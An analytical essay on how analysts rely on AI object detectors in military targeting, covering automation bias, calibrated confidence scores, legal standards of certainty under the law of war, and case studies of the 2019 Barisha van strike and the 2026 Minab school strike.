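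Bansal and colleagues also tried showing the argument for the second-best answer whenever the AI was unsure. This made people less likely to accept its uncertain answers, but didn't significantly improve their accuracy. For an uncertain launcher detection, the equivalent would be to show the evidence for "lorry" as well.

Later studies found similar results. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were 49.8 per cent accurate after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8 per cent accurate after also seeing its explanation, although they became more confident over the course of the task. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that people shown the AI's confidence level followed the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong, whereas detailed reasoning barely changed their reliance on it. An agency should therefore show analysts a calibrated score before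 it pays for explanations.

### Experiments with soldiers and with images

Military staff may behave differently from online workers, especially in decisions about force. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, reported on *Black Box Warfare*, a study in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel made combat decisions using a replica of a real AI targeting system. They were strongly reluctant to follow the system (algorithm aversion), particularly when collateral damage would be high. This runs contrary to the usual fear that people will follow AI too readily. Explanations reduced the aversion and, according to the study, led to more thoughtful evaluation.

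This result and Bansal's both fit the idea that explanations make people more willing to accept AI output. Whether that helps depends on how often the output is correct. The table assumes that an explanation makes an analyst accept ten more of every 100 detections, whether they are right or wrong.

| Detections under review | Extra correct ones accepted | Extra false ones accepted |
|---|---|---|
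| 800 correct, 200 false | 80 | 20 |
| 90 correct, 1,000 false (launcher search) | 9 | 100 |

An explanation that overcomes excessive caution on a well-tested airfield could fill a target list with lorries elsewhere.

Little of this research involves working intelligence analysts. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) randomly gave some of 30 participants an AI tool for an intelligence task, but the participants worked with 50 media articles rather than images. The interviews that Dreslin and Baweja plan may show which displays of uncertainty confuse analysts, but counting the errors that analysts catch requires testing them on cases with known answers.

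Experiments with marked images have mostly used simpler tasks. In *Do Object Detection Localization Errors Affect Human Performance and Trust?* (2024), participants counted fish more accurately when every fish had a correct box, and took about as long as without boxes. *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search* (2019) used a real, imperfect detector to help people find armed individuals in images. They raised fewer false alarms, but how often they missed a target because they never looked directly at it did not change significantly. The groups were small, so a modest improvement is still possible. If imagery analysts behave the same way, a detector will help them dismiss harmless objects more than it helps them find targets they would otherwise overlook.

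The style of the marks also affects how well people search. *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting* (2016) compared all-or-nothing marks with "soft" highlighting, whose strength varied with the classifier's output. On artificial displays, even a fairly weak classifier helped people search when the highlighting was soft, but not when it was all-or-nothing. Soft highlighting faintly shows weak candidates that an operating threshold would remove from the screen.

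### Rejecting good output

Participants in Bansal's experiment saw straight away whether each answer was right, and two of them let a few early results decide how they would treat every later case. One, judging book reviews, tried following the AI "for a few rounds", then stopped after two wrong answers. Two errors are very little evidence, because an AI that is right 84 per cent of the time, as this one was, has about an even chance of making at least two errors in its first ten answers. The other participant, judging beer reviews, made several mistakes alone and then followed the AI every time.

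*Adjust for Trust* (2025) measured trust repeatedly as people worked with an AI. They followed wrong advice most often when they rated their trust at 9 or 10, and rejected correct advice most often when they rated it below 5. Raising or lowering everyone's trust would therefore replace one kind of error with the other.

A whole profession can react in the same way. Target-recognition software of the 1980s and 1990s was so sensitive to weather, lighting and terrain that it strengthened imagery analysts' belief in human judgement, according to *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), a report from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation. That distrust was reasonable for the old software, but it is a poor guide to the reliability of a detector that has passed tests on current images.

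People can die when operators accept a wrong output from an automated system or reject a correct one. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents in 2003 in which a Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification failed, its crews followed a practice of defaulting to the automated settings, and three people were killed. Kahn and colleagues describe the opposite error aboard the USS Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

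Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias. These figures are probably much too high. The AI was right in about half of the trials, so the cadets would have had to reject nearly nine in ten of its correct answers. The count probably includes many trials in which the cadet had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. The researchers caution that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

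### Time, volume and the form of the number

Time pressure seems to increase reliance on advice, but Horowitz and Kahn's experiment can't isolate its effect. Participants switched their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which gave them less time and also showed them less of the aircraft.

The more targets analysts must review, the less time they have for each one. Kahn and colleagues cite an 18th Airborne Corps cell in which 20 people using the Maven Smart System matched the performance of an Iraq-era cell with more than 2,000. If 20 people spent a full eight-hour shift only on review, they would have 9.6 minutes per target for 1,000 targets, but only 1.9 minutes per target for 5,000, the daily capacity that GZERO Media reports for the system. The staffing and capacity figures come from different settings, so this is only an illustration. Reviewers with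 that little time have a strong incentive to accept the system's output without checking it when a case looks easy.

How the system displays a score can also mislead analysts. If boxes turn green at 0.80, an analyst sees a clear difference between scores of 0.79 and 0.81 but none between 0.81 and 0.99. Some people set such a threshold themselves. Of the 409 participants whose descriptions Bansal and colleagues analysed, 24 said they were more likely to accept the AI's recommendation above a certain confidence level. If the system instead puts "very likely" beside a box, the phrase looks like the likelihood of the whole judgement under Directive 203. A percentage avoids both problems but suggests more precision than a small test can support.

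Zhang and colleagues wrote the score as a frequency, telling people how many times out of ten the model was right on similar cases. A detection system could display "In tests on this sensor, about 7 in 10 launcher boxes with this score were correct," which shows the analyst where the number comes from. If no such test exists, it could display "not tested on this sensor" instead. None of the experiments described here compared percentages, words and colours on the same task, so an agency should test the formats on its own analysts.

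### Judging before seeing the output

In the experiments by Horowitz and Kahn and by Zhang and colleagues, people gave their own answer before seeing the advice. At NGA, the model runs first. The experiments therefore measure how people revise a judgement, but not how the model's box affects someone who hasn't made a judgement yet. They also can't measure errors of omission, such as missing a launcher because the software didn't mark it.

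Analysts who give their own answer before seeing the machine's have something to compare it with, but they may also be less willing to change their minds. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* found that each extra point of confidence in a person's first answer lowered the odds of adopting conflicting AI advice by about 42 per cent. This reluctance is useful if confident people are usually right and harmful otherwise.

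An agency can't have people search every image before the detector does without giving up the time it saves. It can reserve independent judgement for detections that are heading for a target list. The review could work as follows:

1. The software shows an image crop without its box, class or score, mixed with crops in which the detector found nothing.
2. The analyst records what is there and how sure they are.
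3. The software then reveals the detection, its score and the source record, and the analyst may revise the answer.
4. If the analyst and the detector still disagree, a second analyst judges the crop without knowing which answer came from the machine.

At 30 seconds per detection, the first two steps would take a little over eight hours for 1,000 detections. Analysts also need to search a random sample of whole images, without AI assistance, for objects the model missed.

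### Testing the reviewers

Agencies can measure how much reviewers defer to the detector by hiding cases with known answers in the normal workload. Twenty false detections are enough to distinguish the two reviewers in the opening example, because the independent one should catch about 18 and the deferential one about nine. The set should also include correct detections, or a reviewer could get a perfect result by rejecting everything. The false detections have to resemble the detector's real mistakes, and the system must remove all test cases before they reach a report or a target list.

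If analysts record an answer before and after seeing the output, the agency can separate useful reliance from blind reliance. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of people monitoring drones for cyberattacks, uses two measures for this. In simple terms they are

reliance on AI = wrong first answers corrected / wrong first answers that met right advice

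self-reliance = right first answers kept / right first answers that met wrong advice

Suppose an analyst starts with the wrong answer in 40 cases where the detector is right, and corrects 30 of them. In another 20 cases the analyst starts with the right answer and the detector is wrong, and the analyst keeps the right answer in 12. The analyst scores 0.75 for correcting wrong answers and 0.60 for keeping right ones. Someone who always accepts the detector's answer scores 1 and 0, and someone who never does scores 0 and 1. The scores leave out cases where the analyst and the detector agreed from the start, which avoids the problem with the West Point figures for aversion.

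Hidden cases also give analysts feedback that their ordinary work rarely provides. Online workers in the experiments by Zhang and by Bansal learned the right answer after every trial, but an analyst may never find out whether a launcher was real. Seeing their results over dozens of cases, sorted by sensor and object type, would give analysts a better basis for trust than the last mistake they happened to notice.

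Automation bias matters more as detectors improve. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. If only one detection in 100 is false, a reviewer can accept everything for hours without any sign that something is wrong.

### Is a person in the process enough?

People searching without a detector also make mistakes and get tired. *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (2023) explains that searching a complex image by eye is slow and effortful, because people inspect one object after another, and that they often miss targets. The paper tested machine cues that point searchers to a likely target. As its title suggests, these cues can be too compelling when they are wrong. SpaceNews reported that University of Missouri software searched about 90,000 square kilometres for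 missile sites in 42 minutes on average, matching human analysts' 90 per cent accuracy and working more than 80 times faster.

The reply is a good argument for using detectors, but it doesn't show that reviewing their output is a sufficient safeguard. Suppose the 90 per cent is recall for both the software and the analysts. If they search separately and their misses are unrelated, together they find 99 per cent of the sites. If they miss the same sites, or if the analysts look only at the software's boxes, the total can't exceed 90 per cent.

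A person working with an AI can be less accurate than the AI alone. Bansal and colleagues reviewed earlier studies in which an AI explained its answers to people who were much less accurate than it was. In one, people working alone identified fake hotel reviews 51 per cent of the time, and the AI did so 87 per cent of the time. People with the AI's help reached only 75 per cent because they overrode it too often.

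Analysts should still be involved in targeting. Average results on familiar test cases don't show what will happen when the sensor changes, and an analyst who knows about the change may then be the only one able to stop a confident but wrong detector. A person also has to judge whom a vehicle belongs to and what it is being used for, because the detector assesses neither. But a command that cites human review as its safeguard should be able to state how many false detections its reviewers catch, and how many correct ones they reject, at their normal working speed.

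## How sure is sure enough for a strike

Even careful reviewers let some false detections through, so a commander considering a strike always faces some doubt about what the detected object is. Decision theory has a formula for calculating how much doubt is acceptable, once someone has decided how bad each kind of error would be. The law sets no numerical limit, and lawyers disagree about whether it should.

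### The break-even probability

Let *p* be the probability that the object is the lawful target the commander takes it for. Let *W* be the cost of a wrongful strike, meaning a strike on anything else, whether or not the person who ordered it broke the law. Let *M* be the cost of leaving a real target alone. Striking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*W*, and holding fire has an expected cost of *pM*. Striking is the better choice only if

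(1 − *p*)*W* < *pM*

which rearranges to

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

If a wrongful strike is 99 times as bad as a missed target, the threshold is 99/100, or 0.99.

| *W* to *M* | Threshold | Wrongful strikes per 100 at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 50 |
| 9 to 1 | 0.90 | 10 |
| 99 to 1 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 999 to 1 | 0.999 | 0.1 |

The ratio of the harm from a wrong strike to the harm from a missed target is a moral and political judgement, so no test can supply it. It also varies from case to case. Hitting the wrong lorry is worse in a market than in an empty desert, and missing a launcher is worse if it is about to fire on a city. A single threshold for a whole campaign would therefore suit few of its strikes.

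The rule works only if *p* is accurate. Suppose a commander strikes 100 objects that the system scored at 0.99. One strike is wrongful if the scores are calibrated, but 20 are if such detections are right only 80 per cent of the time. With *M* as the unit of harm, those 20 strikes do 20 × 99 = 1,980 units of harm, about 25 times the 80 units that would result from holding fire on all 100 objects.

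It is also hard to show that a score of 0.99 is accurate. If 495 of 500 test detections with that score are correct, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 97.7 to 99.6 per cent. The threshold lies inside that range, so even a test of this size can't show whether the detections meet it.

*p* is the probability that the whole judgement is correct, which was only 0.65 in the launcher example. For the probabilities of four steps to multiply to 0.99, each would need to be about 0.9975. A command that applies the 0.99 threshold to the detector's score puts the wrong probability into the formula.

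### Why a second look needs less certainty

Pointing another sensor at the wrong lorry wastes some collection time. If missing a launcher is nine times as bad as wasting that time, the formula gives a threshold of 1/(1 + 9), or 0.10, for taking a second image. A calibrated score of 0.30 would therefore justify a second image but would be far too low to justify a strike.

The second image may greatly raise the probability. Suppose the new sensor reports a launcher for 95 per cent of real launchers and for 1 per cent of other vehicles. A positive report then multiplies the odds by 95. A probability of 0.30 rises to about 0.976, still short of 0.99, and a probability of 0.80 rises to about 0.997. Both results assume that an object that fooled the first sensor is no more likely than any other to fool the second, which is doubtful for a good decoy.

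The chance to look again also raises the threshold for striking now. A commander who holds fire loses the target only if it leaves before the second look. If the risk of that is 10 per cent and the second look would settle the identification, the expected loss from waiting falls from *pM* to 0.1*pM*, which raises the threshold for an immediate strike from 0.99 to about 0.999. A commander who forgot about the second sensor would therefore fire at a probability of 0.995, when it would be better to wait.

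### The rules on doubt and precautions

Under the principle of distinction, a party to a conflict may attack combatants and military objectives but not civilians, unless they are taking a direct part in hostilities, or civilian objects. Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, adds rules for uncertain cases:

- Article 50(1) requires an attacker to consider a person a civilian in case of doubt.
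- Article 52(3) covers objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. In case of doubt, an attacker must presume that nobody is using them to contribute effectively to military action.
- Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it isn't.

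"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances at the time. If a detector scores a vehicle 0.70 for launcher and 0.25 for lorry, the doubt is on record. It is debatable whether Article 52(3) covers that vehicle, since the doubt is about its normal purpose, but Article 50(1) covers the people in the cab.

By April 2010, 169 states had joined the Protocol, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010). The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties. Customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty, contains parallel rules on the conduct of hostilities, according to the ICRC's online casebook. It is disputed how far customary law includes the presumption of civilian status.

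| Text | Who must follow it | What it requires in case of doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol I | States that have joined it | Treat the person or object as civilian, and verify as far as feasible |
| Customary law | All states | Distinction and precautions; lawyers dispute the presumption |
| US Law of War Manual | US Defense Department personnel | Presume protection unless available information indicates a military objective |
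| US rules of engagement | US forces in the operation concerned | May add stricter limits |

None of these texts sets a percentage. According to the US Army's *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), rules of engagement are partly political and can restrict the engagement of certain targets to influence world opinion or limit escalation. A commander may therefore have to hold fire even when the law would permit the strike.

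### What changed in the US Manual

Until 2023, the Pentagon's law of war manual said that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status. It argued that one might demand more certainty than war allows and could encourage defenders to mix military objects with civilian ones. The July 2023 revision reversed this by recognising a legal duty to presume protection, according to the Department of Defense's *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*. No later revision of these passages seems to be public.

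*The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024), a note in an international law journal, quotes the Manual's new wording. Commanders must have an "honest and genuine belief" that the target is a military objective. They may attack with "some doubt" if they act in good faith on the available information and take feasible precautions. "Mere speculation" is not enough. The Manual's example of speculation is a case where the commander knows only that the person is a man of military age.

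The Manual rejects any "fixed standard of evidence or proof". What is reasonable depends on the time and resources available, the risk to civilians from a mistake, the risk to friendly forces and the expected military advantage. Most of these factors would affect *W* or *M* in the formula, but the two tests can still give different answers. If a missed target were as bad as a wrongful strike, the formula would allow an attack at a probability of 0.51, but a person could hardly hold an honest and genuine belief on odds so close to even.

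The revision also lists feasible precautions that commanders can take, such as reviewing the reliability of their information, checking locations against no-strike lists, looking again at previously approved targets and gathering more information, for instance by visual identification. For a detection, reviewing reliability surely includes asking for the detector's test results on that sensor and in that region. Critics say the Manual dangerously lowers the standard by requiring "feasible precautions" rather than "all feasible precautions".

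### "Positive identification" and "reasonable certainty"

US forces call the step before a strike "positive identification", a term NGA also uses when it tells commanders how sure it is of a target. A methodology that the Joint Chiefs of Staff declassified in 2009 defined it as "reasonable certainty" that an object, specified by its function and location, is a legitimate military target. Just Security's *“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting* quotes that definition and notes that Israel also applied the phrase "reasonable certainty" to its 2014 attacks in Gaza.

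The glossary of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) defines positive identification differently, as an identification derived from observing and analysing a target's characteristics by visual recognition, electronic systems or other technical means. This definition does not mention certainty or legal status. A detector that is right 60 per cent of the time could arguably count as one of those means, whereas the older definition would require much more. The 2015 instruction also leaves each combatant command to set its own identification procedures, so a command could adopt a minimum score.

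Under President Obama, a stricter policy for strikes on terrorist suspects outside active war zones required US forces to have "near certainty" that the approved target was present and that no civilians would be killed or injured. The first Trump administration reportedly lowered the standard for the target's presence to reasonable certainty. Just Security points out that being sure a particular person is present differs from being sure that the person is a lawful target. Similarly, detecting a truck does not establish that it is a lawful target.

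Just Security argues that the law requires more certainty when commanders have more time, better intelligence and several chances to strike. It quotes Lieutenant Colonel John Merriam, who wrote that reasonableness may approach certainty at a high headquarters but demands much less of a soldier under fire. The ICRC ties the required certainty to what is reasonably achievable, given the intelligence available, the urgency and the harm a mistake would cause. A second look is usually easier to get at a headquarters than in a firefight, so the ICRC's standard also tends to require more certainty at a headquarters.

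### The case for a number

Two officers can both promise reasonable certainty when one means 75 per cent and the other 95. On those figures, the first would accept 25 wrongful strikes in 100 and the second five, and they might not notice that they disagree. In *2023 DOD Manual Revision*, part of an Articles of War series on the new wording, a lawyer objects that doubt almost always exists in targeting, yet the Manual doesn't say how much certainty overcomes the presumption. Voss (2023) also argues, in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, that the changes create confusion about how to apply them.

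Geoffrey Corn, a law professor, has proposed adding an explicit "quantum of information" to the test of reasonableness. His *Targeting, Command Judgment, and a Proposed Quantum of Information Component* draws on American constitutional law on searches. According to Just Security, he wants specific standards of proof for different situations, with a very high one for attacks on unconventional enemies away from active combat.

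Standards of proof need not be percentages, but someone can check a percentage later. If a command records a probability of 0.95 for each of 200 strikes, about ten should prove wrongful. If 40 do, the command was overconfident and should change how it estimates. A record with only the words "reasonable certainty" doesn't allow this check. The check depends on learning what each strike hit, which may be impossible if the only evidence is a satellite image of wreckage.

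A recorded probability could also help investigators. Trumbull (2026), in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that this law is not suited to giving the public the clarity it wants immediately after an attack kills civilians. Recording the probability and the evidence for it before the strike would at least show what the commander relied on.

### The case against

Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, criticise the habit of treating the required certainty as a single threshold. Merriam objects even to the phrase "reasonable certainty", because it sounds like a fixed quantity of evidence. These are strong arguments against using one number for all strikes, but weaker ones against using numbers at all, because a threshold calculated from *W* and *M* already changes with the circumstances.

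False precision is a more serious problem. In the launcher chain, tests can support the detector's figure, but the 0.80 for "belongs to force X" is an analyst's estimate. Multiplying the two gives a result that looks as exact as a measurement. A commander told "0.65" may not realise that a different analyst could have reached 0.50.

Numbers also make it easy to trade more wrongful strikes for fewer missed targets. If a headquarters under pressure decides that missed targets matter ten times as much as before, the ratio falls from 99:1 to 9.9:1 and the threshold drops from 0.99 to about 0.91. Strikes that were once ruled out would then be allowed on the same evidence, and about nine in 100 strikes at the threshold would be wrongful instead of one. A command that uses only words can make the same trade without anyone seeing it, but a formula can make the trade look like a technical adjustment.

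The best objection is that Article 57 imposes a duty to verify in each attack, whereas an error rate of 1 per cent describes a group of strikes. If a five-minute check of a map would have shown that a building was a clinic, a score of 0.995 doesn't excuse the commander who skipped it. The formula can account for the option of checking, as the second-look example shows, but a simple cut-off on the score leaves it out.

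A tested probability therefore belongs in the evidence for a strike, but it shouldn't authorise one. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* recommends that analysts also tell decision-makers what remains uncertain and what alternative explanations are possible. For example, an analyst might report a 70 per cent chance that the vehicle is a launcher, state how many test images support that figure, name a crane lorry as the main alternative and note that the image is a day old. The commander could then see which check to order next.

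### Whether AI makes verification better or worse

The ICRC accepts that AI tools can inform decisions on the use of force, but holds that people must make the legal judgements. A commander who sees only a score cannot judge whether doubt remains, because that requires knowing where the information came from and how it could be wrong.

The Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine in April 2026 but has not published it. Bloomberg journalists reviewed it, and NDTV carried their report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war, but it also envisions systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. People may then be able to check an action only after the system has begun it, which leaves less time to resolve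 doubt.

Defenders of AI in targeting argue that it can improve verification. The doctrine suggests that AI could quickly compare data from several platforms to corroborate a target. Targeting experts cited in the report hope for automated checks against public sources such as Google Maps, with any anomalies referred to a person. Using a tested tool is arguably a feasible precaution under Article 57 if it can reveal a bus beside a launcher within seconds.

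How reliable a model must be depends on how the command uses it. A model used to find reasons to cancel a strike can help even if many of its warnings are false, because each false warning causes only a short delay. If the command uses the same model to propose targets, a false detection may lead to a wrongful strike. The argument for using AI to check targets therefore doesn't justify using its detections to fill a target list.

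### What the score leaves out

FAS's *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* describes a 2016 Pentagon manual that defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary. The manual's example is a front company that ships lethal aid for a terrorist network. From above, the company's warehouse may look like any other warehouse, and a detector could correctly label either one "building" with a score of 0.99.

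No-strike lists also depend on how buildings are used. A school, a barracks and a school occupied by soldiers may have identical roofs and differ only in use. According to Prospect's *The US guided missile attack on a school in Minab* (2026), the United States hit a school in Minab in February 2026 after relying on out-of-date information about the building's use. A perfect building detector would not have prevented that error, because it would not have shown what the building was used for.

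A score for "launcher" also doesn't show whether the crew is trying to surrender, how many civilians live next door or whether destroying the launcher would still bring a military advantage. Even if the identification were certain, the commander would still have to consider the civilians next door, because the rule of proportionality prohibits attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

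## Two strikes: Barisha in 2019 and Minab in 2026

A strike can go wrong even when every detection behind it is correct. This seems to have happened in October 2019 near Barisha, a village in north-western Syria, where Maven reportedly found a van that people had missed. In February 2026, US missiles hit a school at Minab in southern Iran. The main error there was outdated information about a building, and accounts differ on how much AI contributed.

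### The van at Barisha

On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Most US surveillance was focused on the compound. According to Shabibi, who wrote for The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters fired on a van carrying three men. Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo died. The third man, Barakat Ahmad Barakat, lost his right hand and later part of the arm.

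Maven's role in the raid became public only in 2026, in Manson's book, as Shabibi acknowledges in *Maven's dawn* (2026), the Airwars version of his article. *Point, click, destroy* also mentions that the US used Maven in the raid, but it reviews the same book, so it isn't independent confirmation. The claim is plausible, since a Lawfare review of the book describes another raid in which an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. The public accounts of Barisha give no score, class label or time for the detection.

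The best source on the minutes before the strike is NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023). It draws on a redacted Pentagon assessment from June 2020, which NPR obtained by suing, and on interviews with Barakat. The sequence was as follows:

1. At the start of the operation, troops fired two volleys near the village to keep civilians indoors. Barakat said he and his friends saw no such warning.
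2. At 11.26 p.m., troops saw the van approach an intersection where US forces had engaged combatants moments before. It turned towards the compound, with ground troops about 344 metres ahead.
3. The van drove 165 metres down that road, and US forces did nothing to ward it off.
4. At 11.27 p.m., an aircraft fired warning shots 15 to 20 metres in front of the van.
5. The van kept going and US forces hit it. The men fled, and US forces fired at them again.

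NPR calculated that even at 15 miles an hour, the driver had only two or three seconds to react on an unlit road. At that speed, the van would have taken about 25 seconds to cover the 165 metres and would still have been about 27 seconds away from the troops. There was probably time for an earlier warning, although soldiers who had just been in a fight had reason to fear an approaching vehicle.

### What "hostile intent" rested on

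General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded the operation, said the van had shown "hostile intent". The Pentagon's assessment was that the men posed a threat because they did not heed the warning fire. The strength of that conclusion depends on how many innocent drivers would have stopped in the time the men had.

Suppose there was a 30 per cent chance that the van was hostile before the warning shots. If it drives on, the odds that it is hostile are multiplied by the share of hostile drivers who drive on divided by the share of innocent drivers who do. A second sensor's report also multiplies the odds. The shares in the next table are invented.

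| Time to react | Hostile drivers who drive on | Innocent drivers who drive on | Probability that the van is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 seconds | 95% | 90% | 0.31 |
| 20 seconds | 95% | 10% | 0.80 |

If hardly anyone could have stopped in time, driving on is almost no evidence of hostility. An earlier warning would have given the driver a chance to stop, and failing to stop would then have given the commander stronger evidence of hostility.

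Later findings weakened other evidence against the men. A US pilot took secondary explosions as a sign that the van carried weapons and explosives, but the Pentagon's reviewers could not establish what had exploded. A defence official said in 2019 that, according to initial reports, US helicopters had taken fire from the van, but an official wrote in a 2020 email that there had been no shooting from it.

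If Maven did detect this van, it got the first two steps in the earlier launcher example right by detecting an object and classifying it as a vehicle. The error was in judging whose vehicle it was and what the men in it were doing. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US military on reducing civilian casualties, described the strike to NPR as a misidentification.

A more sensitive detector can make such mistakes more frequent. If a commander wrongly judges one in 20 innocent vehicles to be hostile, and the software doubles the number of innocent vehicles the commander reviews, the number of wrongful strikes doubles too. Better recall helps here only if the people deciding have enough time and information to identify the extra vehicles.

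### How the Pentagon reviewed the claim

The Pentagon rejected the claim that the men were civilians. Its analyst had recommended writing a top-secret annex to support describing them as "unlawful enemy belligerents", if the intelligence allowed it. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, told NPR in March 2023 that it had no record that anyone had produced the annex. The reviewers questioned whether NPR's sources were truthful but apparently never contacted Barakat.

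The evidence that the men were civilians is modest, but it is more than the Pentagon has published against them. Relatives told NPR (2020) that the two dead men, who were cousins, ran a van service. The Zomia Center, a group that represents victims of military strikes, has receipts showing that Barakat was taking olives to a press in the days before the raid, though they don't prove what he was doing that night.

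*Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm*, by an Airwars researcher in Just Security, examines the 14-page assessment. The reviewers said they doubted the claim partly because the photographs of the van had no metadata, the embedded record of when and where a picture was taken. Facebook, WhatsApp and most similar services strip this record automatically. Airwars found no mention of metadata in 93 earlier requests for information from the US military, and it does not seem to appear in about 1,300 other civilian-harm reviews either. It is reasonable to want the time and place of an image, but without metadata investigators can still compare a picture with other images of the site or speak to the person who took it. They could also publish the time and location of Maven's detection, which would be more useful than the metadata of a photograph from the next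 day.

Ryan Goodman, a former Pentagon legal adviser, told NPR that the assessment looked at whether troops had acted reasonably on the information they had, but did not properly establish whether they had made a mistake. A military that wants to measure its error rate has to include reasonable decisions that killed the wrong people.

In August 2024, MPR News' *The Pentagon is reinvestigating if troops killed civilians* reported a second review. The Public's Radio's article of the same title said the review was to make a "final determination" of whether the men were civilians. Shabibi writes that the Pentagon never released the results.

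### Did Maven raise civilian deaths?

Shabibi's headline pairs the US military's introduction of AI with a rise in civilian deaths. The figures come from Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, according to Manson. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the data, which cover strikes that Airwars attributed to US forces. The deaths per strike are calculated from the summary's totals.

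| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The remaining 19 deaths came from a higher rate per strike.

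The rise in the share of harmful strikes could be due to chance. The share rose from one in seven of 64 strikes (about nine) to one in five of 153 (about 31), a difference of six percentage points with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about minus 4 to plus 17. A few strikes with many victims could also account for the higher number of deaths per strike. Both totals are minimum counts, so better local reporting in later years would raise the second total even if the strikes were no more harmful.

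Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which removed the requirement of near certainty for strikes there. Around the same time, officers lower in the chain of command became able to approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. Any of these changes could have increased strikes and civilian deaths without Maven. The "before" period also includes some time under the looser rules, so a month-by-month count would be more informative than two blocks of two years.

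It is unclear how much US forces used Maven in those years. According to Lawfare, special operators at first found the software useless and disconnected it, but later found that it could sometimes help them detect people and vehicles. Strikes from the months when it was disconnected fall in the "after" period but can't be used to measure its effects.

Maven may still have contributed. Shabibi points out that the rise in strikes is consistent with the project's aims of finding more targets and speeding up targeting. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known conflicts. If commanders were less careful there, extra detections could have done more harm than elsewhere. But the same lack of care would have raised civilian deaths even without AI, which makes Maven's share harder to isolate.

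To separate the two, researchers would need to know which strikes relied on Maven and compare them with other strikes made in the same months, under the same rules and on similar targets. The Pentagon classifies that information and may not always have it. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) investigated strikes in Iraq in February 2024 that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior official had boasted that AI helped to identify the targets, but Central Command later said it "did not know" about AI's role.

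Shabibi acknowledges that drawing significant conclusions about AI's role in civilian harm is "nigh impossible" with so little disclosure. The article's data therefore can't show that Maven caused the deaths, and they don't support the claim that it has made strikes safer either.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, US forces hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab. The Tomahawk missile strike resulted from "outdated" targeting information, according to preliminary findings reported in early March and cited in Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*.

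The number of people killed at Minab is uncertain. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* (The Straits Times) gives Bloomberg's count, and *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) gives the figures that the city's general prosecutor announced in early April. An opinion article by Hudson gives the range of the Iranian authorities' figures. Democracy Now!'s *Speeding Up the “Kill Chain”* gave a higher estimate in March.

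| Count | Total dead | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | more than 150 | at least 123 children |
| Minab prosecutor | 156 | 120 students, 26 teachers and ten others |
| Iranian authorities, various | 155 to more than 175 | mostly students and teachers |
| Democracy Now! | more than 170 | mostly girls |

The prosecutor's count is the most detailed. The ten others in that count are seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and a teacher's unborn child. Of the 120 students, 73 were boys and 47 were girls, which contradicts the description of the victims as mostly girls. Bloomberg's figure of 123 may include children who weren't students at the school. By any of these counts, the Minab strike is among the worst US targeting errors in decades, and Bloomberg called it the deadliest of this century for children.

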